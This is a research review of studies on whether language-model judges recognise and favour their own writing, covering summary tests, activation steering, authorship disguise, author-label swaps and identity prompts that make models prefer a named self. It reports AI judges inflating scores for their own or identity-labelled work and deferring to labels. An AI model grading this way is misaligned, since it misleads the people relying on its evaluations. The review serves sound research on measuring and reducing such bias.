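In the coding tests by Pombal and colleagues, judges favoured their own failed programs only when they identified the programs as theirs. We would expect this if models favour their own writing because it is their own. But a judge can do that only if it can tell that it wrote the text. It usually receives the text in a new conversation with no record of the old one, so it has to infer authorship from the phrasing, opinions or mistakes.

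### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models recognise their own writing and whether that recognition leads them to prefer it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised the same articles, in one sentence for XSUM and three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers standardised the formatting so that it would not reveal a summary's author.

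In the pairwise test, a model saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, it had to identify its own summary and pick the better one. In the single-text test, the model saw one summary and either judged whether the text was its own or rated it from one to five.

When shown two summaries, one of them its own, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better than chance overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any real degree, and even GPT-4 usually answered that it had not written its own summaries. The results for Llama 2 are shaky, because it changed 89% of its pairwise answers when the order of the summaries changed.

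The models also preferred their own summaries when comparing pairs, most strongly over human ones. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality, but they could compare the models with each other. If two models agreed on the better summary in every pair, the rates at which they chose their own would add up to 100%. The rates added up to more than that, so for some articles each model preferred its own summary. This does not show that the models chose worse summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues later applied their correction to this task, GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries less often than another model's.

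The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 of the articles. Both models reached over 90% accuracy, and training on one collection improved recognition on the other. The versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

### What the linear relation can show about cause

The researchers increased a model's ability to recognise its own writing and found that its self-preference rose too. They tested this within the same model because, in a comparison between different models, stronger ones might score higher on both measures. They treat the result as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but not as proof.

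They also considered the reverse explanation, that training had improved the models' summaries and the higher quality made them easier for the models to identify. But when models compared summaries written before and after the training, they chose the new ones only 46% of the time on average. This average excludes versions whose writing had broken down completely.

Any extra training might have increased self-preference, so the researchers trained other versions to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. Recognition and preference followed the same linear relation in these versions.

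A sceptic can reply that a single cue may drive both self-recognition and self-preference. Suppose a model's summaries are usually longer than the alternatives, and training makes the model rely more on length. It will then choose its own summary more often both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which is better, even if neither judgement affects the other. The versions trained on length and readability would show the same relation for the same reason.

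Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that a model may recognise its own writing by a cue such as length, in which case the cue is not a rival explanation to recognition. But length could also raise the quality score directly, which would make it a rival explanation, and the linear relation between self-recognition and self-preference can't rule that out.

Training may also have taught the models to choose their own summary regardless of the question. Both questions ask for a choice between two summaries, so a model that has learned to choose its own when asked which it wrote may keep doing so when asked which is better.

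In another test, the prompt labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. With XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever one was labelled as their own, but there was no clear effect with CNN/DailyMail summaries or with Llama 2. A stated author can therefore affect the verdict, but this does not show that models identify the author when there is no label.

### Models that claim the best answer

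In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea of security questions, such as "What was your first teacher's name?" They asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write questions whose answers would help them recognise themselves. All ten models then answered the questions without being told their purpose. After removing answers that named a model or company, the researchers asked each model to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

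Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only 30% of the time. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers as their own. The pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models pick the answer they consider best, regardless of who wrote it.

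Some of the apparent successes came from habits that are easy to spot. For example, Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal. Llama recognised 88% of its answers that contained a refusal and 67% of its answers with neither a refusal nor an opening remark, so these habits do not explain all of its success.

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. In one task, each model read all the texts and said whether it had written each one. In the other, it picked the author of each text from a list of the ten models.

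On the yes-or-no task, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy for the shorter texts and 72.3% for the longer ones. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts. When asked to name the author, the models were right about 10–11% of the time, roughly what random guessing would give. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of guesses for the shorter texts and 97.7% for the longer ones, though these models had written only 40% of the texts.

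A model can score below 90% and still recognise its own writing to some extent. For example, a model that claimed 60% of its own texts and only 40% of the others would be right 60% of the time. The near-random results on the naming task are stronger evidence of failure, although that task also requires a model to know its own name. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" could not be the author because no such model existed yet.

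The models' written reasoning also suggests that they relied on reputation. They often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a "not merely X but Y" construction. The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference. That is reasonable if recognition means being able to identify who wrote a text, but a judge could respond to signs of its own authorship without being able to report them.

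### How the choice of task changes the result

These studies' results differ partly because their tasks differed. Panickssery and colleagues included human summaries, which were the easiest for models to tell from their own, while the other two studies used only text written by models. The pairwise test in Panickssery and colleagues' study also let the model compare two texts, whereas the yes-or-no task required it to judge each text alone.

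A model's score also depends on the quality of the alternatives. A model that always picks the better text as its own will appear to recognise its writing when the other texts are weak, and will score below chance when they are strong. GPT-4 could have scored 73.5% this way, without recognising its own summaries, if it rated them better in about three pairs out of four.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, varied these choices within one study of up to 21 models, using summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions and computer programs. Models generally recognised their own writing better when shown a pair of texts than when shown a single text. They did worse when the prompt presented the candidate texts as their own earlier replies than when it placed them in the user's message.

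Models were better at recognising their own writing against weaker writers, and often did worse than chance against stronger ones. In pairs, the models that recognised their own text more often also tended to prefer it more often. Depending on the kind of text, recognition accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in preference. This supports Davidson and colleagues' view that models claim as their own the text they consider better.

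But quality may not fully explain self-recognition. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how often each judge would pick out its own text from a pair if the other writer had the same Chatbot Arena rating. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 judges, and clearly above it for 17. This suggests some recognition beyond quality, though a model's overall rating is a poor measure of how good a particular text is.

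They also trained models to claim another model's writing, for example by training GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own. This training shifted the model's preference towards the text it had learned to claim. Unlike Panickssery and colleagues' training, it separates claiming a text from having written it. The shift could still come from a learned habit of choosing that kind of text. A useful comparison would be to train GPT-OSS to correctly attribute the same text to Qwen and see whether its preference also shifts.

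### Changing the activations inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A direction in those activations is a particular pattern of change across many of them. Researchers steer a model by adding that pattern while it runs, which can change its output without further training.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for a direction related to authorship. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery of the summary study.) They first checked whether the model could recognise its own writing. After they cut the texts to equal length, the model could no longer reliably tell its own text from that of other chat models, but it could still tell it from human text. When it judged one text at a time, it was 52% to 66% accurate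 across the four collections, while the base model was at chance.

Perplexity explained these judgements poorly. In one collection, the model's own continuation of a text had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs. The model could have identified its own writing in nearly every pair by choosing the continuation with lower perplexity, but its answers barely followed perplexity.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the direction by comparing the model's activations for its own and human texts in 290 pairs where it had identified both authors correctly. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could make the model claim or deny having written nearly any text. Removing the direction reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model seems to use it when answering. Adding or subtracting it had little effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, which suggests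 that the direction doesn't simply represent agreement.

They also applied the pattern only while the model was reading a text, not while it was answering, and this still changed which text the model identified as its own. However, the pattern was most active on cheerful, conversational texts and least active on unpleasant or technical ones. The model may therefore be judging whether a text sounds like an assistant wrote it, which would explain why it could not distinguish its own writing from that of other chat models.

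This experiment did not measure preference. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to steer preference directly as Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers built some steering patterns by averaging differences in activations and others by optimising a pattern to change the verdict. For comparison, they trained the model on examples of preferred verdicts. The table shows how often each method overturned Llama's original choice when the prompt did not reveal which model wrote each summary.

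| Method | Own summary chosen, other was better | Own summary chosen, own was better | Other summary chosen, other was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged steering | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised steering | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would change every verdict in the first column and none in the others. Averaged steering removed nearly all the unjustified choices of Llama's own summary, but also most of the justified ones. It seems mainly to have pushed the model towards GPT-3.5's summaries, whether or not they were better. Optimised steering overturned about half of the justified choices, both of Llama's own summary and of GPT-3.5's.

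Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the activations, but they did not test whether their steering changed self-recognition. To test whether recognition affects preference, researchers could apply Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction to a summary and ask the model only about its quality. A higher rating for the same text would be much better evidence that it does.

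### Disguising the author

Another approach is to make a judge's answer harder to recognise and see whether the judge still prefers it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each answer gave an option and a short reason. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, judges were more likely to choose their own answer if they also identified it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

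Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This reduced recognition in the five main judges, and they chose the correct answer more often. Mahbub and Feng also tested four other judges:

| Judge | Chose the right answer, before | After | Recognised its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
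| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Both effects are small, and Mistral's results don't fit the recognition explanation well. It rarely identified its own answer, but it chose that answer in about 73% of the cases where the answer was wrong. Its low recognition rate could be misleading if many of its recognition judgements changed with the order of the texts and were counted as failures. If not, Mistral showed strong self-preference with almost no explicit recognition.

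The edits are unlikely to have had their effect by making the answers worse. People who compared the original and edited versions for Mahbub and Feng noticed no difference in quality, and the edits affected judges much less when the answer came from another model. Familiarity remains a possible explanation. Replacing a word that a model chose with one it gives a lower probability should make the text less predictable to that model in particular. Mahbub and Feng based their method on this observation, which comes from work on detecting AI text.

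They then tried to hide authorship more thoroughly by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own style. Both recognition and self-preference rose, although both should have fallen if recognition depended only on style. With the style matched, the judge could still choose the answer it agreed with and identify it as its own.

Style still had some effect. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option when it was paired with an explanation they had written themselves, even though they had originally chosen another option. Judges therefore seem to favour both familiar wording and familiar opinions.

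Rewriting computer programs produced a similar reduction in self-preference, but did not always reduce recognition. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own programs with GPT-3.5's, rewriting raised the rate at which it chose the correct program from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own program barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably only about 22 pairs, so this is weak evidence that an edit can reduce self-preference without making the author harder to identify.

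### Familiar style, authorship and group membership

A model may process its own text differently without being able to say that it wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured models' certainty about the next token as they read different answers. Each of five chat models was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading the other four models' answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference.

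Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but they trace part of it to an internal signal of how surprising each token is. It therefore overlaps with familiarity. Models could also report when someone else had written the beginning of their reply, but through a different mechanism. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that models check such text against what they had intended to write. This check would not help a judge that sees a text for the first time in a new conversation, because the judge has no earlier intention to compare it with.

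Recognising a text as AI-written is a different task from recognising it as one's own. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether people or AI had written various German texts. In six open models, simple classifiers trained on the activations separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and often favoured the wrong one. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own chat messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. This was a hard test, because the messages imitated students' writing and Laubrock had some of them revised to sound less like AI. Even so, the results from the open models show that a model can contain information about AI authorship that its answers don't reflect.

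Even a correct answer about who wrote a text would not show that the model regards the writer as a member of its own group. The table shows how much each experiment establishes.

| Experiment | Detecting a familiar style | Judging "I wrote this" | Holding "the writer is one of us" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Possible cue | Tested, along with preference | Not tested |
| Davidson and colleagues | Possible cue | Tested, no consistent ability | Not tested |
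| Bai and colleagues | Possible cue | Tested, mostly failed | Not tested |
| St. Amand and colleagues | Possible cue | Tested, depends on the task | Not tested |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Found in the activations | Changed by steering | Not tested |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Not isolated | Not tested, only preference changed | Not tested |
| Mahbub and Feng | Changed by editing | Tested, along with preference | Not tested |
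| Asvin G. and Lindsey | Measured through certainty | Tested for inserted text | Not tested |
| Laubrock | Found in the activations | Not tested, the choice was human or AI | Not tested |

Poor self-recognition could still contribute to AI–AI bias. If a judge can tell its own text from human text but not from other models' text, it might treat all AI writing as its own and favour it. It would then prefer AI text in general, with little extra preference for its own, as Żatuchin found. This would not require any sense of belonging to a group. But most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested rarely identified any text as their own, so the mistake would have to affect their verdicts without appearing in their answers about authorship.

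## What changes when models are told who wrote a text or who they are

Models are often poor at identifying who wrote a text, but experimenters can name an author in the prompt, then ask the model to judge the same text under a different name. Because the text stays the same, neither its quality nor its familiarity to the model can explain a change in the verdict. A label may change how predictable the model finds the words after it, since the model takes the whole prompt into account, but the label would still be the cause of the change in verdict.

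Swapping the labels doesn't show why they matter, because "AI" and "human" also carry expectations about the writing. But if identification with AI systems were the main influence, the label "AI" should help a text and "human" should hurt it.

### One story in thirty styles

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in each style. Judges saw Queneau's passage next to GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style.

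The judges were 556 people and 13 models. Some saw no authors' names. Others saw true labels, which credited one passage to Queneau and his translator and described the other as "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". A third group saw the same labels swapped. In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 versions, and each model then judged every model's versions against Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI text.

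| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's text | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's text | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models, text by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

The shift is the last percentage minus the one before it. People and models both chose the AI text more often when it was labeled as human-written. All 13 models in the first study shifted in this direction, each by more than the human average.

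The original labels gave the human text an unfair advantage because they named a celebrated author, Queneau. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". They also tried labels that favoured the AI text, "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". They report shifts of similar size with both sets of labels, so Queneau's fame can't be the main reason for the shift.

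One exercise bans the letter "e", a rule that any person can check. Wright's passage obeys it, while GPT-4's contains nine e's. Models chose GPT-4's passage in 11 of 38 trials with true labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31. Language models are bad at tasks that involve single letters, so they may have relied on the label because they could not check the rule.

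In the second study, the same model judged the same two passages under both true and swapped labels in 5,846 cases. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of them, and its stated reasons usually changed too. For example, models praised Wright's phonetic spelling of a Cockney accent under true labels, but Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" under swapped labels. Because the models gave their reasons after choosing, these may be justifications rather than causes of the choice.

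### Deference to the human label

These results are the opposite of what we would expect if judges favoured other AI systems as members of their own group. In the second study, the true label usually named an AI model other than the judge, and on average it made judges considerably less favourable to the text. The effect varied between pairs of judge and writer, from a shift of 70 points towards the human label to one of about 7 points towards the AI label.

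Without labels, the models in the first study chose GPT-4's passages less often than people did, so they had no AI–AI bias to begin with. The experiment can't show whether a label would overturn a strong existing preference for AI text, such as the one Laurito and colleagues found for GPT-4's advertisements. Adding true and false labels to those advertisements would test this directly.

A defender of the identification hypothesis can reply that the models are repeating a human prejudice. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to compare human and AI versions of Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI versions. For the Wikipedia introductions, they chose the AI version 35% of the time when it was labeled as AI-written and 68% of the time when it was mislabeled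 as human-written. A model trained on human writing could pick up the same prejudice.

By Haverals and Martin's measure, the shifts in Zhu and colleagues' study were between 32 and 37 points for the three kinds of text. People can therefore be as sensitive to these labels as the 13 models were. Haverals and Martin describe the models as amplifying the human bias. This is true relative to the people they tested, but the difference may depend on the task and the participants.

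Haverals and Martin also suggest that training on people's ratings makes models deferential, because it teaches them to treat human judgement as the standard. Giving the same labelled passages to base models, which have not had this training, could separate this explanation from imitation. If base models also preferred the passages labelled as human, imitation of human writing would be enough to explain the preference.

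Either account is compatible with a hidden preference for AI that the label suppresses. But identification with AI would then be hard to use as an explanation, because it would have to influence the verdict only when nobody mentions AI. In those cases the judge has to detect AI authorship for itself, and models often do that badly when asked directly.

An AI label doesn't always count against a text either. According to Chae and colleagues, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown, so an AI label was better than an unknown source. This ranking looks like a judgement of each source's likely reliability, with no obvious sign of group loyalty.

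### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

Because Haverals and Martin's judges chose between two labelled passages, the shift could reflect a reward for the human label, a penalty for the AI label, or both. Chae and colleagues could separate the two because their judges scored each item on its own, first without a label and then with one.

The items were the selections of ready-made story elements from their blind test, in which they found no average self-preference after controlling for quality and strictness. They made 40 pairs for each of the ten judges, matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally in the blind test. Each model had made only 30 selections, so some appeared in more than one pair. The judge then scored both selections in each pair under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".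 The table shows the average scores out of seven.

| Who really made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores more for selections labelled as another model's.

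These labels name no company or product, so reputation can't explain the difference. Neither can identification with AI in general, because "another language model" is also an AI system. The experiment had no label for human work, so it can't show whether the judges would have preferred an unfamiliar AI's work to a person's.

A model told that it chose these story elements could score them higher because it infers that they met its standards, rather than out of favouritism. Similarly, someone who finds an old shopping list in their own handwriting may assume there was a good reason for every item on it.

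A follow-up with research proposals gives some support to this more complicated picture. Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite the proposals to reduce differences in style, then attached the same two labels. The "own" label raised scores for novelty, excitement and overall merit by about 0.2 points out of ten, but lowered scores for feasibility by about 0.1 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. Simple favouritism should not lower feasibility scores, so the label seems to change what the judge expects of the work.

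### A model's name and its reputation

Labels with real names also make it hard to separate self-preference from the name's reputation. Suppose the name "Claude" on a text raises Claude's score for it by 0.5 points. If the name also raises GPT's and Gemini's scores by 0.5 points, it has a good reputation among models. If it raises theirs by only 0.1, the other 0.4 is particular to Claude and could reflect self-preference.

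According to Chae and colleagues, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores from different judges and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to disparage itself, but the same pattern would appear if models in general scored texts labelled "Claude" higher and texts labelled "Gemini" lower, without giving special weight to their own names.

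*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) put a supposed author's name in the file name, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Popov wrote the four documents, which had never been online. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each document's writing quality from 0 to 10, 152 times under each of six file names. The table shows how much each name changed the score compared with "Document.md". The figures for the rivals' names are published averages, and the others are derived from comparisons that Popov reports.

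| Judge | Own family's name | A rival's name | "Sergey" | "Chen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Claude raised its scores for texts labelled as a rival's, but it raised them almost as much for texts labelled with the human name "Sergey", so the increase seems to apply to any named author. Gemini lowered its scores for texts labelled with a rival's name and nearly as much for those labelled with its own family's name, so the reduction was mostly for AI names in general.

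Even these averages hide large differences between documents. Claude scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points higher when it was labelled as Claude's own than when it was labelled as a rival's, but it scored part of a popular book 0.56 points lower. Repeating each request 152 times makes the averages for these four documents very precise but doesn't make them a reliable guide to other documents.

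The effect of Claude's name also depended on how the judge received the text. For the exam answer, the name raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov sent the text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. When Claude Opus passed the same text to copies of Sonnet, the name had almost no effect. When the copies read it as an uploaded file, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check on one document, but an effect that changes direction with the delivery method is hard to interpret as a model's stable view of itself.

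Popov then had the three model families write 90 texts and repeated the test with more labels. This time, all three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. This agrees with Haverals and Martin's finding, although the effect is much weaker.

Whatever led GPT and Gemini to favour their own families' work among the 90 texts was mostly in the writing rather than the author's name. With no author named, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from the judges' strictness and the writers' general appeal, Gemini scored its own family's 0.55 points higher, and Claude scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. Replacing a rival's name with the judge's own on these texts added only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, and had no clear effect for Claude.

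In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) swapped model names in a more technical task. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose security measures to protect computer networks on a limited budget. The four models then rated the plans on a six-point scale. The plans were anonymous in one round and carried the wrong model's name in another, so that Claude, for example, saw ChatGPT's plan labelled as Claude's.

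When a plan carried the judge's own name instead of being anonymous, ChatGPT rated it 0.33 points higher and Claude 0.11 higher, while Gemini rated it 0.26 lower and Grok 0.19 lower. The average change across the four was zero, and Malacaria and Zhang conclude that this panel may have no self-preference. The published averages cover only each judge's response to its own name, so they can't show whether ChatGPT favoured itself or whether the name "ChatGPT" would have raised the other judges' ratings too.

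A label that described the plan's quality had a much larger effect. Malacaria and Zhang included a deliberately poor plan, which the judges rated 1.76 when it was anonymous. Calling it the "optimal defender" raised its rating to 3.44. Judges evidently treat labels as evidence of quality, even when they have enough information to check the plan. A developer's name could affect ratings in the same way if models associate it with good or bad work.

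### Telling a model which model it is

The label experiments change what a model is told about an author, but Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed what a model was told about itself.

In a word-association task, a prompt listed pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "joy", "wonderful", "war" and "failure", and asked the model to write one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". The score is the percentage of words the model assigned in its own favour, meaning pleasant words to itself and unpleasant words to its rival. A score of 50% means no preference.

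On the public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured their own names, with scores from 87% to 98%. Lehr and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-4o through its API, which programs use to send requests to a model. The preference disappeared, with GPT-4o scoring 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o could not identify itself when they used it through the API. Chat websites add a system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't normally see, which usually names the model. An API request may not include this information. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model that could reliably identify itself would have corrected it.

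To test the idea, they added one line to the system prompt that gave the model either its true identity or that of its rival in the comparison. They used the same task to measure preferences between the models' makers and between those companies' chief executives (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). The table shows how much each model favoured the first name over the second.

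| Model | Comparison | Told the truth | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% |
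| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Amodei | 80.2% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 97.3% | 95.9% |

The preference followed the identity in the prompt. When GPT-4o was told it was Gemini, it gave almost all the pleasant words to Gemini and the unpleasant ones to GPT. Preferences between companies also mostly reversed. Preferences between chief executives shifted in the same direction but did not reverse, and one of the four changes was not statistically significant. Gemini preferred Pichai whichever model it was told it was, and GPT-4o preferred him to Altman even when told it was ChatGPT. The models seem to have had existing preferences between the two men that the prompt could shift only slightly.

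The extreme percentages exaggerate how strong the preference is. In the API test without an identity, GPT-4o's average was close to 50%, but the published figures imply that its individual answers varied about as widely as possible. In most of them, it must have given nearly all the pleasant words to one name and nearly all the unpleasant words to the other, with the favoured name changing between answers. If a model tends to sort the words this way, a slight preference for one name can produce a score near 100%. The experiment shows that identity reliably determines which name the model favours, but it doesn't show how strongly the model favours it.

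### Ruling out priming and role-play

The line "You are ChatGPT" might make a model prefer GPT just by mentioning ChatGPT. To test this, Lehr and colleagues tried "You are not ChatGPT". That line didn't produce the same preference for GPT and often increased the preference for the other model.

They also told models that they were "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist. The models then favoured Kingo and its equally fictional developer, Ramp AI. Because the models could not have learned a good opinion of either in training, this rules out reputation as the explanation much more firmly than swapping the names of real models does.

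Role-play is harder to exclude. A model that reads "You are Gemini" may be acting as it expects a character called Gemini to act. Lehr and colleagues added instructions to be neutral and unbiased, assuming that a model playing a role would follow these too. Gemini's preference did not change, and GPT's fell only slightly. But people who favour themselves often believe they are being fair, and a model could imitate them. A model given no identity also assigned pleasant words to "me" and unpleasant words to "not me", which suggests that the preference doesn't require a named character, though the model could have learned it from the self-regard common in human writing.

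Lehr and colleagues next tested whether identity affects decisions. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who praised one model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots that used one model or another. With its true identity as ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered medical chatbot at 4.77 out of seven and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When the prompt said that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one at 5.12.

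In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned identity. Most differences were less than a quarter of a point. Gemini was less consistent than GPT-4o. Even under its true identity, it rated the Claude-powered medical chatbot as safer than the Gemini-powered one. Assigning Gemini an identity moved its ratings in the expected direction but didn't always produce a preference for itself.

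### Preference for a name, not for AI

These experiments provide the best evidence that a model's identity can cause a preference, because they change only a line telling the model who it is. The model has no text of its own to recognise, and differences in quality or familiarity between the two names can't explain why its preference follows the identity it is given. Earlier experiments linking self-recognition with self-preference could not rule out those other causes as cleanly.

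The models favour whichever identity the prompt gives them, and the company behind that name, rather than AI systems in general. GPT, Gemini and Claude are all AI systems, so a model that favoured AI as a group would have no reason to pair one with pleasant words and another with unpleasant ones. The preference is also not tied to the model's real name or developer, since one false sentence about its identity made GPT-4o disfavour both.

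This doesn't explain why a Llama model would choose GPT-4's advertisement over a human seller's, and it may not explain much of the self-preference in grading experiments either. Lehr and colleagues note that most research on language models uses APIs, where a model may be unable to identify itself by name, and GPT-4o showed no average preference for its own name under those conditions. The preference for "me" could still matter if a judge recognised a text as its own. Chae and colleagues supply that information directly with the label "your own selection", and scores rise.

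The same method could test whether a model identifies with AI. An experimenter would need to compare "AI" with "human" and vary whether the prompt describes the model as an AI system or a person. If the preference followed that description, it would be evidence of attachment to a category, and comparisons between rival products can't provide such evidence.

### When models recommend AI

Models can also favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which careers to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. Each prompt asked for five ranked recommendations and did not mention AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and was usually ranked first when it did. It appeared in nearly every list on studies and start-ups, but in only 41% of those on investments.

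Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often good advice should mention AI. To look for bias, they had the models estimate salaries for jobs in US government records. They matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs of the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%.

In another label swap, they then changed only the job titles. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, which shows that the title itself affects the estimate. The recorded salaries for the matched AI jobs were only 2.7% higher, but it is less certain that the models exaggerate the value of AI skills. The records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for the type of job, which may not include everything an employer pays for AI skills. Some of the apparent overestimate could therefore reflect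 real pay.

A third test used official counts of the degrees and other credentials that US institutions awarded. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for similar programmes in other areas of computing. Because both groups were in computing, a general bias in favour of technology is a less likely explanation. The overestimates may still reflect the publicity around AI, or an assumption that a fast-growing field had more graduates than it did.

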